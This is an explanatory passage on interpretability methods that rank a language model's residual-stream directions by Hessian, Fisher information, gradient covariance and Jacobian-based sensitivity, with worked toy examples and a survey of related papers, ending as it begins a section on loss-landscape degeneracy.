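# Finding important directions in a language model's activations with the Hessian, Fisher information and gradient covariance

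## Directions in the residual stream and what it means for one to matter

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Some researchers look for directions, which are fixed combinations of the numbers that might each represent a single quantity, such as a word's position in the text. There are infinitely many combinations, so researchers need a rule for choosing among them. One family of rules ranks directions by how strongly a small change along them would affect the model's error or the activations in later layers. The Hessian, the Fisher information and the gradient covariance are matrices that measure such effects, and the interaction basis combines a measurement of this kind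 with how much the activations vary. It is an open question whether people can also describe what the directions with large effects represent.

### The residual stream and its coordinates

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token position a vector, a list of numbers whose length is fixed for the model. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard test subject. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer adds to it. An attention layer, which consists of several heads working in parallel, adds information copied from other positions. An MLP layer, a small ordinary neural network, adds the result of a computation at the same position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021)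 calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original encoding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads the stream through one matrix and adds its result back through another. The stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token.

A direction is a unit vector in this 768-dimensional space. The activation along a direction is the dot product of the stream with that unit vector, a single number for each token. A basis is a set of directions, at most 768 here, that is enough to rebuild every activation vector.

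The coordinates in which the computer stores the vector form one such basis, but nothing in the architecture gives an individual coordinate a meaning that a random direction lacks. Elhage and colleagues point out that if we rotate everything the layers write into the stream, and undo the rotation inside every matrix that reads from it, the stored numbers change but the model computes the same function. Researchers therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis.

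Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the argument on a trained model with 200 million parameters, after replacing a normalisation step that depends slightly on the coordinates. Randomly rotating the whole model barely changed its loss, the average penalty for poor predictions, which stayed at about 3.02 nats. However, in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen if all directions are alike. They mainly suspect Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the update to each stored weight separately and so treats the stored axes differently from other directions. When they trained models with random rotations built in, the outliers disappeared from the stream and the models performed just as well, so the outliers seem to be a by-product of training that the model doesn't need.

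Elsewhere in a network, the coordinates can be special because a function such as a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, acts on each one separately. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* that an invertible linear map applied before a ReLU can be replaced by an equivalent map after it only if the map just reorders the coordinates and rescales them by positive factors. They also found that single units were more interpretable than rotated mixtures of them in image networks with a ReLU at the layer in question, but not in networks without one. No such function acts on the residual stream of a transformer, so anyone who wants to interpret it has to find the directions some other way.

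Whatever basis we choose, the model may represent more features (properties of the text) than the stream has dimensions. This is called superposition, and it uses directions that are not orthogonal (at right angles). It is possible because a space of several hundred dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly orthogonal directions, and it causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers hold about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which creates pressure towards superposition.

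Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, leave open whether features are in superposition, form an ordinary basis that does not line up with the neurons, or combine the two. They chose to test the ordinary basis because it is the simpler hypothesis. If features are in superposition, any method that returns a basis will return some directions that blend several features, however well it ranks the directions.

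### Variance and its weakness

The usual first attempt at a better basis is principal component analysis (PCA). It collects activations over many tokens, subtracts their mean, and finds the direction along which they have the greatest variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance at right angles to those already found, until it has a full basis. PCA takes little compute and needs no labels, but it doesn't account for how the activations affect the rest of the network. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, the PCA basis includes a direction along which activations vary a great deal even if that direction has no effect on later activations.

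In real models, the directions with the most variance can have little effect on the output. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) found that two directions account for 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's final activations, and that removing the variation along both has almost no effect on the model's performance. Quemy kept the mean activation in place during the removal. This matters because some coordinates of the stream have a huge, almost constant value that the model depends on, and setting them to zero breaks the model. Quemy then pushed the activations by equal distances along different directions and measured how far the predicted distribution moved. The eight directions of highest variance moved it by 0.12 nats on average, eight random directions by 0.56, and eight directions chosen by Fisher information by 6.0.

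Conversely, a direction can matter even if activations barely vary along it. This is easiest to see in a network whose task is known. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input, one easy (a linear function) and one hard (a highly nonlinear one). The network answers both perfectly on new inputs, and its last layer reads both answers in the same way. In the layer just before, the easy answer accounts for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Somebody who looked only at the top principal components would miss the hard answer.

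A language model's predictions can also depend heavily on directions with little variance. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the highest-variance directions in blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2. Keeping eight directions, which hold about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the same uncertainty, so lower is better.) Keeping 256 directions, which hold 99.9% of the variance, still raised it to 145.

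Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, gives an example in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction based on the average effect of an activation on the model's chance of producing that word, now or later. For a typical concept, the part of its vector built from a few of these directions holds only 6–7% of the vector's variance. When the researchers swapped one concept for another along that part, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector, with both changes scaled to the same size. Some of this success is expected because the method selects directions for their effect on words, but the gap is still large for such a small share of the variance.

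The mismatch between variance and effect on the output is less general than the GPT-2 figures suggest. In the final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models that Quemy measured, the subspace with the most variance roughly coincides with the one that most affects the output. Quemy also reports that variance never concentrates in a few directions in Pythia, but the only Pythia model in that study has 70 million parameters. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction carries about 93% of the variance in layers 3 to 6 of Pythia-160M, compared with 4–5% in untrained copies. The results may differ because of model size or the choice of token positions. Either way, high variance is weak evidence that a direction matters until someone has checked what the later layers do with it.

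### Gradients, Jacobians and eigenvectors

As a toy example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, *a* and *b*, and the next layer computes two outputs, 3*b* and 0.1*a*. Over the data, *a* has variance 100, *b* has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated.

The gradient of a quantity lists how fast it changes as each coordinate changes. The gradient of the output 3*b* is (0, 3), because moving *a* does nothing and each unit of *b* adds 3. The gradient of 0.1*a* is (0.1, 0). Stack the gradients of all the outputs as rows and the result is the Jacobian:

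$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^{\top}J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the Jacobian *J* by a small step in the activation gives the resulting step in the output. In a real network, this is an approximation that holds only for small steps, and *J* differs from token to token. For a unit vector *v*, $v^{\top}J^{\top}Jv$ is the squared length of the output step that *v* causes, which measures the direction's effect.

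An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor. The *a* axis is an eigenvector of $J^{\top}J$ with eigenvalue 0.01, and the *b* axis is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9. The diagonal (1, 1) is not an eigenvector, because the matrix sends it to (0.01, 9), which points in a different direction. PCA uses the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances of the activations. It therefore ranks *a* first, by 100 to 1, while $J^{\top}J$ ranks *b* first, by 9 to 0.01.

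Salfati proposes defining importance as variance times sensitivity. In the toy case, *a* scores 100 × 0.01 = 1 and *b* scores 1 × 9 = 9, so *b* still ranks higher, but by a much smaller ratio than with sensitivity alone.

Salfati also reports that in GPT-2 sensitivity is about the same along all 768 principal directions, but it could still differ widely along the directions of another basis. In the toy layer, one axis is 900 times as sensitive as the other, yet sensitivity is about 4.5 along both unit-length diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1) before scaling, because each is an even mixture of the two axes. The reason to compute eigenvectors is to find a basis that separates the most sensitive directions from the least sensitive, if one exists.

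### Channels, and four tests for one

A direction can have a large effect on the output without having a meaning. For directions that do have one, a useful notion is a channel, which is a direction or small subspace of the residual stream that carries one describable quantity from the components that write it to those that read it.

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) gives a clear example in GPT-2 small. After "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Certain attention heads write a signal that stops a later head from copying "John". Merullo and colleagues found that most of the signal from one of these heads lies along a single direction. On 200 similar sentences, they replaced that head's output with points along this direction. Scaling the value one way made the later head avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way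 made it avoid the second, regardless of what the names were. The value along this direction therefore represents the position of the name to avoid.

A channel can also be wider than one direction. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses the weights alone to score how well each writer's output directions line up with each reader's input directions. Wang used the scores of all the heads to derive a two-dimensional subspace that PCA does not pick out. Deleting it destroys 82–96% of induction (copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token) in six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The deletion was needed because alignment in the weights shows only that information could pass between two components.

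Four tests separate a channel from a direction that merely has a large effect or a suggestive top ten.

A description of a direction should predict the activation along it over its whole range. People usually label a direction by looking at the tokens where its value is most extreme, which can be misleading. Bushnaq and colleagues show a direction in GPT-2 small whose highest values fall mostly on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H, and whose lowest fall on "cos" and similar tokens. A label based on these tokens doesn't explain the text at intermediate values, where most of the data lies, so they conclude that it is probably wrong.

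Changing the value encoded along a direction should change the output in the way the direction's description implies. A direction can track a quantity accurately without the model using it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a direction in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that encodes the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Pushing the activations through the full range of encoded values, 0 to 0.93 nats, changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text. Pushing along a representation of surprise changed the entropy by roughly the intended amount. Lampinen and colleagues call something a representation only if an observer can reliably decode its content and intervening on it changes behaviour as expected.

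The direction should also stay the same when someone recomputes it from different data. If the two eigenvalues in the toy case had both been 4.5, any pair of perpendicular directions could have been the eigenvectors, and a slightly different sample could have turned them by any angle. Near-ties are common when a matrix has hundreds of eigenvalues. Quemy found a related problem in GPT-2 small. Keeping only a 32-dimensional linear subspace fitted on one collection of Wikipedia text gave a perplexity of 236 on that collection and 316 on another. Nonlinear encodings fitted on the same text did about equally well on both, so the gap was evidently not just because the second collection was harder.

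Finally, the direction should interact with few directions in the next layer. Bushnaq and colleagues measure this by cutting the connections between individual directions in adjacent layers, weakest first, and counting how many must remain for the model to keep its performance. The reasoning is that a direction carrying one quantity should feed a few specific computations, whereas an arbitrary mixture will feed nearly all of them. This is the most debatable of the tests, because a direction can carry one clear quantity that many later computations use. In GPT-2 small, the directions that track a token's position have a clear meaning but connect to most of what an attention layer produces. The word directions in Claude also feed an unusually broad set of later components. Dense connections therefore count against a direction only when we can't identify what it carries.

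Four kinds of evidence bear on whether sensitivity finds channels. A derivation can show that a basis has some desirable property under certain assumptions, but not whether a trained model meets them. Experiments on small networks can test a method against known answers. For example, researchers know the sine and cosine terms that a transformer trained on modular addition tends to compute, so they can check whether a method recovers them. But such a network may not need superposition, so success there may not carry over to language models. Researchers can also inspect directions in an actual language model, which is what they want to describe, but a match between a direction's label and some text is only a correlation. Interventions can establish cause, but a large enough one takes the activations outside anything the model meets in normal use. Also, a method that selects directions for their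 effect on the output will, if computed correctly, return directions that change the output, so a large change is weak evidence that a direction is meaningful unless researchers predicted what the change would be.

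## How the Hessian, Fisher information, gradient covariance and Jacobian measure sensitivity

A language model's Jacobian differs from token to token, so researchers have to average sensitivity over many contexts. They also have to choose whether to measure changes in the scores for the next token, in the probabilities, or in the loss. The four matrices in this section reflect different choices. They can rank the same directions in opposite orders, mainly because they give different weights to tokens that the model predicts with confidence.

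### Definitions

Let $h$ be the activation vector at one token position, with $d$ coordinates. The later layers turn it into a vector $z$ of logits, which are the scores for the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. If the next token in the text is $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

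With the rest of the text held fixed, $z$ is a function of $h$, and its Jacobian $J$ has $V$ rows and $d$ columns. (Through attention, $h$ also affects predictions at later positions. Researchers who want to include those add up one Hessian or Fisher matrix per position.)

The first derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The second derivative is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$, where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal. It doesn't depend on $y$, because $y$ enters the loss only through the linear term $-z_y$. The chain rule then gives the gradient and the Hessian with respect to the activation:

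$$\nabla_h L = J^{\top}(p - e_y),$$

$$\nabla_h^2 L = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)J + \sum_j \big(p_j - [e_y]_j\big)\,\nabla_h^2 z_j .$$

The activation Hessian is the average of $\nabla_h^2 L$ over a dataset. Its $J^{\top}(\cdot)J$ part is the Gauss-Newton term, which is the Hessian we would get by replacing the network with its linear approximation. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) explains this for weights instead of activations. The sum over $j$ is the second-derivative term, which contains the curvature of each logit multiplied by the model's error on that token. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split for a vector added to the activations to steer a model.

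The Fisher information is the average outer product of the gradient with itself when $y$ comes from the model's own predictions:

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\nabla_h L\, \nabla_h L^{\top}\big] = J^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[(p - e_y)(p - e_y)^{\top}\big]J = J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)J.$$

The last step holds because $e_y$ has mean $p$, so the expectation is the covariance matrix of $e_y$. Therefore, for softmax with cross-entropy loss, the Fisher information equals the Gauss-Newton term. Martens proves this for a wider class of losses that includes squared error. The result requires counting the softmax as part of the loss, because counting it as part of the network changes the Gauss-Newton matrix.

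To see what $F$ measures, take a unit vector $v$ and write $u = Jv$ for the logit changes that a small step along it causes. Then

$$v^{\top}Fv = \sum_j p_j u_j^2 - \Big(\sum_j p_j u_j\Big)^2,$$

which is the variance of the logit changes when each token is weighted by its probability. A step that raises every logit by the same amount scores zero, as it should, because softmax cancels it out. The Fisher information also predicts how far a small step $\delta$ moves the output distribution. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, writes this out for a language model's residual stream: the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}F\delta$.

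The gradient covariance uses the same outer product but takes $y$ from the data. Machine-learning papers usually call it the empirical Fisher, but many statisticians use that name for the matrix $F$ above, averaged over a dataset (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*).

The averaged Jacobian product is the mean of $J^{\top}J$. Researchers can compute it for the logits, or for the activations in any later layer, which doesn't involve probabilities. For logits, it gives a token with a probability of one in a billion the same weight as the most likely token. It also gives a high score to a step that raises all the logits equally, even though that step doesn't change the output probabilities.

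For a single context, all four matrices contain $J^{\top}AJ$ and differ in the middle factor $A$:

| Matrix | Middle factor $A$ | Extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Hessian | $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$ | curvature of the logits, weighted by error |
| Fisher information | $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$ | none |
| Gradient covariance | $(p - e_y)(p - e_y)^{\top}$ | none |
| Jacobian product | identity | none |

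### When they agree

Suppose that in some context, the text continues with token $j$ a fraction $q_j$ of the time. Averaging the middle factor of the gradient covariance over these continuations gives

$$\mathrm{diag}(q) - qq^{\top} + (q-p)(q-p)^{\top}.$$

If the model's probabilities are exactly right, so that $q = p$, this is the Fisher factor. The second-derivative term also averages to zero, because its weights average to $p_j - q_j = 0$. The Hessian, the Fisher information and the gradient covariance are therefore identical if $q = p$ in every context. No comparable condition makes $J^{\top}J$ agree with them, because it doesn't use the probabilities.

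The Hessian and the Fisher information also agree wherever the later layers are linear in $h$. In a network built only from linear maps and ReLUs, this is true everywhere except at the points where a ReLU switches on or off. Transformers also contain normalisation steps and the softmax inside attention, which both have nonzero second derivatives. Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Curvature Gap*, derive the exact Hessian of a transformer block with respect to its weights and conclude that these two components make the second-derivative term non-trivial. Azizi and colleagues say that the Gauss-Newton term typically dominates for activations. These statements are compatible, since one is about weights and the other about activations, but the size of the second-derivative term is worth checking in any particular model. One quick check is to look for negative eigenvalues in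 the activation Hessian, which must come from the second-derivative term because the Gauss-Newton term can't have any.

Negative curvature can also cancel positive curvature when the Hessian is averaged over contexts. If a direction has curvature +5 in one context and −5 in another, its curvature in the average Hessian is zero, although the loss responds strongly in both. Contributions to the other three matrices are never negative, so they can't cancel. Martens argues that researchers can therefore estimate the Gauss-Newton matrix from part of the data more reliably than the Hessian.

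### The effect of confident predictions

Take a model with two possible outputs, 0 and 1, and a two-dimensional activation $(a, b)$. A single logit $s = 3a + 0.5b$ sets the probability of output 1, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The gradient of $s$ is $(3, 0.5)$, so

$$J^{\top}J = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $J^{\top}J$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, 9.25, with eigenvector along $(3, 0.5)$. The first derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ is $p - y$, and the second is $p(1-p)$. Because $s$ is linear in $a$ and $b$, its own second derivatives are zero, so the Hessian is $p(1-p)\,J^{\top}J$. The Fisher information is the same matrix. One example with label $y$ contributes $(p-y)^2 J^{\top}J$ to the gradient covariance.

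| | $J^{\top}J$ | Fisher factor $p(1-p)$ | Label-based factor $(p-y)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.5$, either label | unchanged | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $p = 0.99$, correct label | unchanged | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| $p = 0.99$, wrong label | unchanged | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

The Fisher and label-based factors are equal when the model is undecided. When it is confident and right, the Fisher factor is 25 times smaller and the label-based factor is 2,500 times smaller. If one label in a hundred is wrong, as expected for a calibrated model, the average label-based factor is 0.0099, the same as the Fisher factor. But if the model is overconfident and one label in ten is wrong, the average is 0.098, about ten times the Fisher factor.

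With only one logit, confidence changes the size of the eigenvalue but leaves the eigenvector alone. The ranking of directions can change once we average over different contexts. Suppose half the contexts are as above, with $p = 0.99$ and correct labels. In the other half, the logit is simply $b$ and the model is undecided. The averaged sensitivities along the two axes are then:

| | Along $a$ | Along $b$ |
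|---|---|---|
| Jacobian product | 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Fisher information | 0.045 | 0.126 |
| Gradient covariance | 0.00045 | 0.125 |

The Jacobian product ranks $a$ first by about 7 to 1, but the Fisher information ranks $b$ first by about 3 to 1, and the gradient covariance ranks $b$ first by nearly 300 to 1. So the directions reported as a language model's "most sensitive" may depend heavily on how many of the tokens were easy to predict.

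Even in the confident contexts, $a$ may be important, because it could be the reason the model is confident. At $p = 0.99$ the logit is about 4.6, so lowering $a$ by 1.53 brings the probability down to 0.5, which is a KL divergence of 0.64 nats. The Fisher approximation predicts only 0.10 nats, because it assumes that the sensitivity at the starting point holds for the whole step. The same could happen with a direction that encodes that a bracket is open. The model would be almost certain of the closing bracket, so small changes along the direction would barely matter, but removing the information would ruin the prediction. $J^{\top}J$ is the better guide for a direction like this, though the Fisher information is better for predicting how small changes affect the output probabilities.

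This problem arose in *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), which trains a small network to find a one-number feature from gradients with respect to a language model's weights. The models often gave the correct German article such a high probability that the gradients for it were close to zero, which made training unstable. The solution was to use gradients for an alternative article to which the model gave a low probability.

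### Criticism of the gradient covariance as a substitute for the Fisher information

Researchers often use the gradient covariance in place of the Fisher information because they can build it from gradients that training code already computes. Kunstner and colleagues argue that this substitution is usually a mistake. They study using these matrices to improve training, so they differentiate with respect to weights, but the algebra is the same for activations.

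The gradient covariance, also called the "empirical Fisher", isn't a sample-based estimate of the Fisher information. It uses labels from the data, while the Fisher information uses labels drawn from the model, so the two matrices don't converge with more data unless the model's probabilities are correct. In least-squares regression, each example's contribution to the gradient covariance is multiplied by its squared error. As the fit improves, the gradient covariance shrinks to zero, while the Fisher information approaches the true Hessian. In a one-parameter example from Martens, the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$ has curvature 1 everywhere, and the Fisher information is also 1. The squared gradient is $\theta^2$, which measures distance from the minimum rather than curvature. It's 100 at $\theta = 10$ and 0.01 at $\theta = 0.1$.

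Kunstner and colleagues argue that the two matrices agree after training only if the model can represent the true probabilities and there is enough data to find them, so agreement after training, a common defence of the substitution, can't be assumed. They tested this on logistic regression, a simple classifier. At the minimum of the loss, the matrices were close when the data matched the classifier's assumptions but could be very different when it didn't. Accuracy was at least 85% in the mismatched cases and only 73% in the matched one, so high accuracy is not enough to justify the substitution.

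This criticism only partly applies to language models. Text is unpredictable, so a model can't reduce its loss on new text to zero, and its gradients don't all vanish as they would for a model that has memorised its training set. But the algebra for a single context still applies, and some models are better calibrated than others. The substitution gives a reasonable rough estimate for a well-calibrated model and a large sample, but it's less reliable for a small sample dominated by easily predicted tokens.

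A simple alternative is to draw one label from the model's predictions for each example. Kunstner and colleagues point out that this gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher information and takes the same amount of computation as the gradient covariance. However, the estimate is noisy for confident predictions. In the binary example at $p = 0.99$, a sampled label gives a factor of 0.0001 in 99 draws out of 100 on average and 0.98 in the other one, and there is a 37% chance that 100 draws will include no unlikely labels. At $p = 0.5$, every draw gives exactly 0.25. Soen and Sun (2021), in *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning*, derive the general formula for the variance of the estimate. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of draws and depends on the fourth moment of the output distribution, which is large compared with the squared variance when rare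 outcomes matter. Computing $J^{\top}(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top})J$ directly avoids this sampling noise.

Bell's measurements of ten language models, with 124 million to 14.8 billion parameters, show how much sample size can matter. The paper's theorems are about the Fisher information, but all its measurements use the gradient covariance, and Bell doesn't claim that the two are equal at the sample sizes used. In Mistral-7B and two 14-billion-parameter models, the top 128 eigenvectors account for over 99% of the total of the eigenvalues, compared with about 58% in the smaller TinyLlama and Phi-2. These figures are hard to compare because Bell used 200 gradients for the larger models and 2,000 for the smaller ones. A covariance built from 200 gradients has at most 200 nonzero eigenvalues, so the top 128 must account for at least 64% of the total. Bell also found that splitting the 200 samples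 in half gave unstable subspaces. The results suggest that sensitivity in the larger models is concentrated in relatively few directions, but they don't yet identify those directions reliably.

### Consistent and input-dependent effects

The gradient covariance is uncentred, meaning that nobody subtracts the mean gradient before taking outer products. If $g$ is the gradient for one token and $\bar g$ is its mean over the data, then

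$$\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}] = \bar g \bar g^{\top} + \mathbb{E}\big[(g - \bar g)(g - \bar g)^{\top}\big].$$

The mean part, $\bar g \bar g^{\top}$, measures effects that are consistent across inputs, while the centred part measures effects that vary with the input. Suppose the gradient along one direction is +2 for every token. A small push along it always raises the loss, and the mean part contributes $2^2 = 4$. Along a second direction, at right angles to the first, the gradient is +2 for half the tokens and −2 for the other half. Its mean is zero, so the mean part contributes nothing and the centred part contributes 4. If the gradient is zero in every other direction, both directions are eigenvectors of the full matrix with eigenvalue 4, and we can't tell from the eigenvalue alone which kind of effect we've found.

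We expect many channels to have an effect that changes sign from one input to the next. For example, GPT-2 small has a direction that represents which of two names to avoid. Pushing the activation one way along it should help when the first name is the answer and hurt when the second name is. But an arbitrary mixture of unrelated computations could also have an effect that changes sign. To tell a channel from such a mixture, researchers need to check whether some property of the text predicts the sign.

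The mean part may be small in practice. In GPT-2, each layer adds a trained bias vector to the residual stream. The gradient of the training loss with respect to this bias is the sum of the activation gradients over all positions, including the activations' effects on later predictions. Training pushes this sum towards zero, so the mean gradient over the training data should also be close to zero. This argument doesn't apply to models without such biases, to narrow sets of prompts, or when researchers replace the loss with another quantity, such as the difference between two logits. In the last two cases, the mean part can be large, and it would give the direction to push the activations to change the loss or other quantity on most of the prompts.

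Some researchers want consistent effects to count for more. *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) describes Lee's modification, which adds a second copy of $\bar g \bar g^{\top}$ to the uncentred matrix. In the example above, the extra copy would raise the eigenvalue of the consistent direction to 8 and leave the other at 4.

### Dependence on the coordinates

To say that one direction is more sensitive than another, we have to compare steps of the same length, and length depends on the coordinates. Suppose we describe the activation by $h' = Rh$, where $R$ is any invertible matrix, and adjust the next layer to undo the change. The gradient becomes $R^{-\top}g$, so a sensitivity matrix $S$ becomes

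$$S' = R^{-\top} S R^{-1}.$$

If $R$ is a rotation, the eigenvalues stay the same and the eigenvectors rotate with the activations, so they still describe the same directions. Sensitivity matrices, like PCA, can therefore find important directions even when the individual stored coordinates have no particular meaning.

If $R$ stretches some axes more than others, however, the eigenvectors generally describe different directions. In the binary example, the most sensitive direction was $(3, 0.5)$, which is mostly $a$. If we measure $b$ in units six times as large, so that $b' = b/6$, the logit becomes $3a + 3b'$ and the most sensitive direction becomes $(1, 1)$. In the original coordinates, this direction is $(1, 6)$, which is mostly $b$. The model computes the same function, and any particular step has the same effect on its output, but the change of units changes which steps have length 1.

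Godfrey and colleagues show that when no nonlinear function is applied to each coordinate of a layer separately, the next layer can absorb any invertible linear map, including a stretch. In networks with residual connections, the connected layers must share the same map. Transformers are a partial exception, because most of them divide the residual stream by its overall size before each layer uses it. A stretch changes that size, so the stretched model isn't exactly equivalent to the original. Ordinary length therefore has some role in the computation, but this doesn't show that a step of length 1 is equally realistic in every direction.

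One response is to measure each direction relative to how much the activations vary along it. In the toy layer from the previous section, this gives the same scores as variance times sensitivity. More generally, if $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, it becomes $R\Sigma R^{\top}$ in the new coordinates, and the product $\Sigma S$ becomes

$$R\Sigma R^{\top} R^{-\top} S R^{-1} = R(\Sigma S)R^{-1}.$$

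This matrix has the same eigenvalues as $\Sigma S$, and its eigenvectors are the old ones multiplied by $R$, so they describe the same physical directions as before. A method that combines variance with sensitivity in this way, such as the interaction basis, can therefore give an answer that doesn't depend on the units, but the answer depends more on the dataset, because the dataset sets the variances.

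### Active subspaces and the average gradient outer product

Ranking directions by their average squared gradient predates its use on language models. Engineers often want to know which of a simulation's many inputs matter. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, give the example $f = e^{0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2}$. Testing one input at a time shows that $x_1$ matters more than $x_2$, but misses that $f$ depends on only one combination of them. It changes fastest along $(0.7, 0.3)$ and is constant along $(0.3, -0.7)$. Their method averages $\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}$ over the inputs and takes its eigenvectors. They prove that each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope of $f$ along its eigenvector, and call the span of the top eigenvectors the active subspace. If the remaining eigenvalues are exactly zero, $f$ is constant along the remaining directions.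 They also warn that if $f$ varies only in a small region, a random sample of gradients may miss the directions that matter. A sample could likewise miss a channel that a language model uses only in rare contexts.

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues call the same matrix the "average gradient outer product" in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). For a network with several outputs, it is the averaged $J^{\top}J$. They propose that training makes $W^{\top}W$, where $W$ is a layer's weight matrix, roughly proportional to the average gradient outer product for that layer's input. If so, the input directions that most affect the output can be found from the layer's weights alone. They prove this proportionality for certain simplified forms of training and test it with ordinary training on 121 classification tasks, where the median correlation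 between the two matrices is above 0.85. Some correlation is expected because, by the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a layer's input is $W^{\top}$ times another vector. The average gradient outer product therefore has the form $W^{\top}BW$, and their substantive claim is that $B$ acts roughly like a multiple of the identity. The networks were fully connected, without attention or a residual stream.

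In one of their examples, a network trained to detect lipstick in photographs of faces was 90.8% accurate, but a sensitivity matrix unexpectedly showed that the network was most sensitive to the pixels around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lips lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2. The sensitive directions were easy to interpret partly because people can see what a group of pixels depicts, which isn't true of the coordinates of a residual stream.

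Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, apply the method to language models. They label prompts by whether a concept, such as harmfulness or a particular writing style, is present, and train a separate nonlinear predictor at each layer to recover the label from the activations. They then compute the predictor's average gradient outer product and use the top eigenvectors as directions for the concept. As few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough. The method did not consistently beat simpler ones at detecting hallucinations from a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B. When they applied directions learned from question answering to hallucinations in general, it had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for linear regression. On the question-answering data itself, logistic regression was slightly more accurate, at 92.8% against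 91.6%. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) includes the method as one of five ways to extract concept directions.

The gradient in this work is that of the added predictor, not the language model, so the top eigenvector is the direction that most affects the predictor's guess about the label. The language model's later layers might not use that direction. Beaglehole and colleagues address this by adding the directions to the activations, and they report that this shifts the model's output towards the chosen concept. These directions are also easier to interpret than those from the loss-based matrices, because the researchers choose the concept before they look for the direction. An eigenvector of the Hessian, the Fisher information or the gradient covariance has no label, so somebody has to work out afterwards what it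 represents, if anything.

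## The argument from loss-landscape degeneracy

One reason to expect sensitive directions to be meaningful comes from the network's weights. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue that trained networks are degenerate, in the sense that many settings of the weights give the same function, and that training favours degenerate solutions. Some of the degeneracy comes from linearly dependent activations, and some from combinations of activations that don't affect the output. If the Hessian with respect to the weights approximately splits into an activation part and a Jacobian part for each layer, researchers can find these redundancies without computing the full Hessian. A description of the network that leaves them out should be easier to interpret.

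The linear algebra in this argument holds up well, but the steps before and after it, from training to degeneracy and from degeneracy to interpretability, are much less certain.

### The learning coefficient

The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the network's weights. Near a minimum, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how quickly this volume shrinks as $\epsilon$ does:

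$$\lambda = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{d \log V(\epsilon)}{d \log \epsilon}.$$

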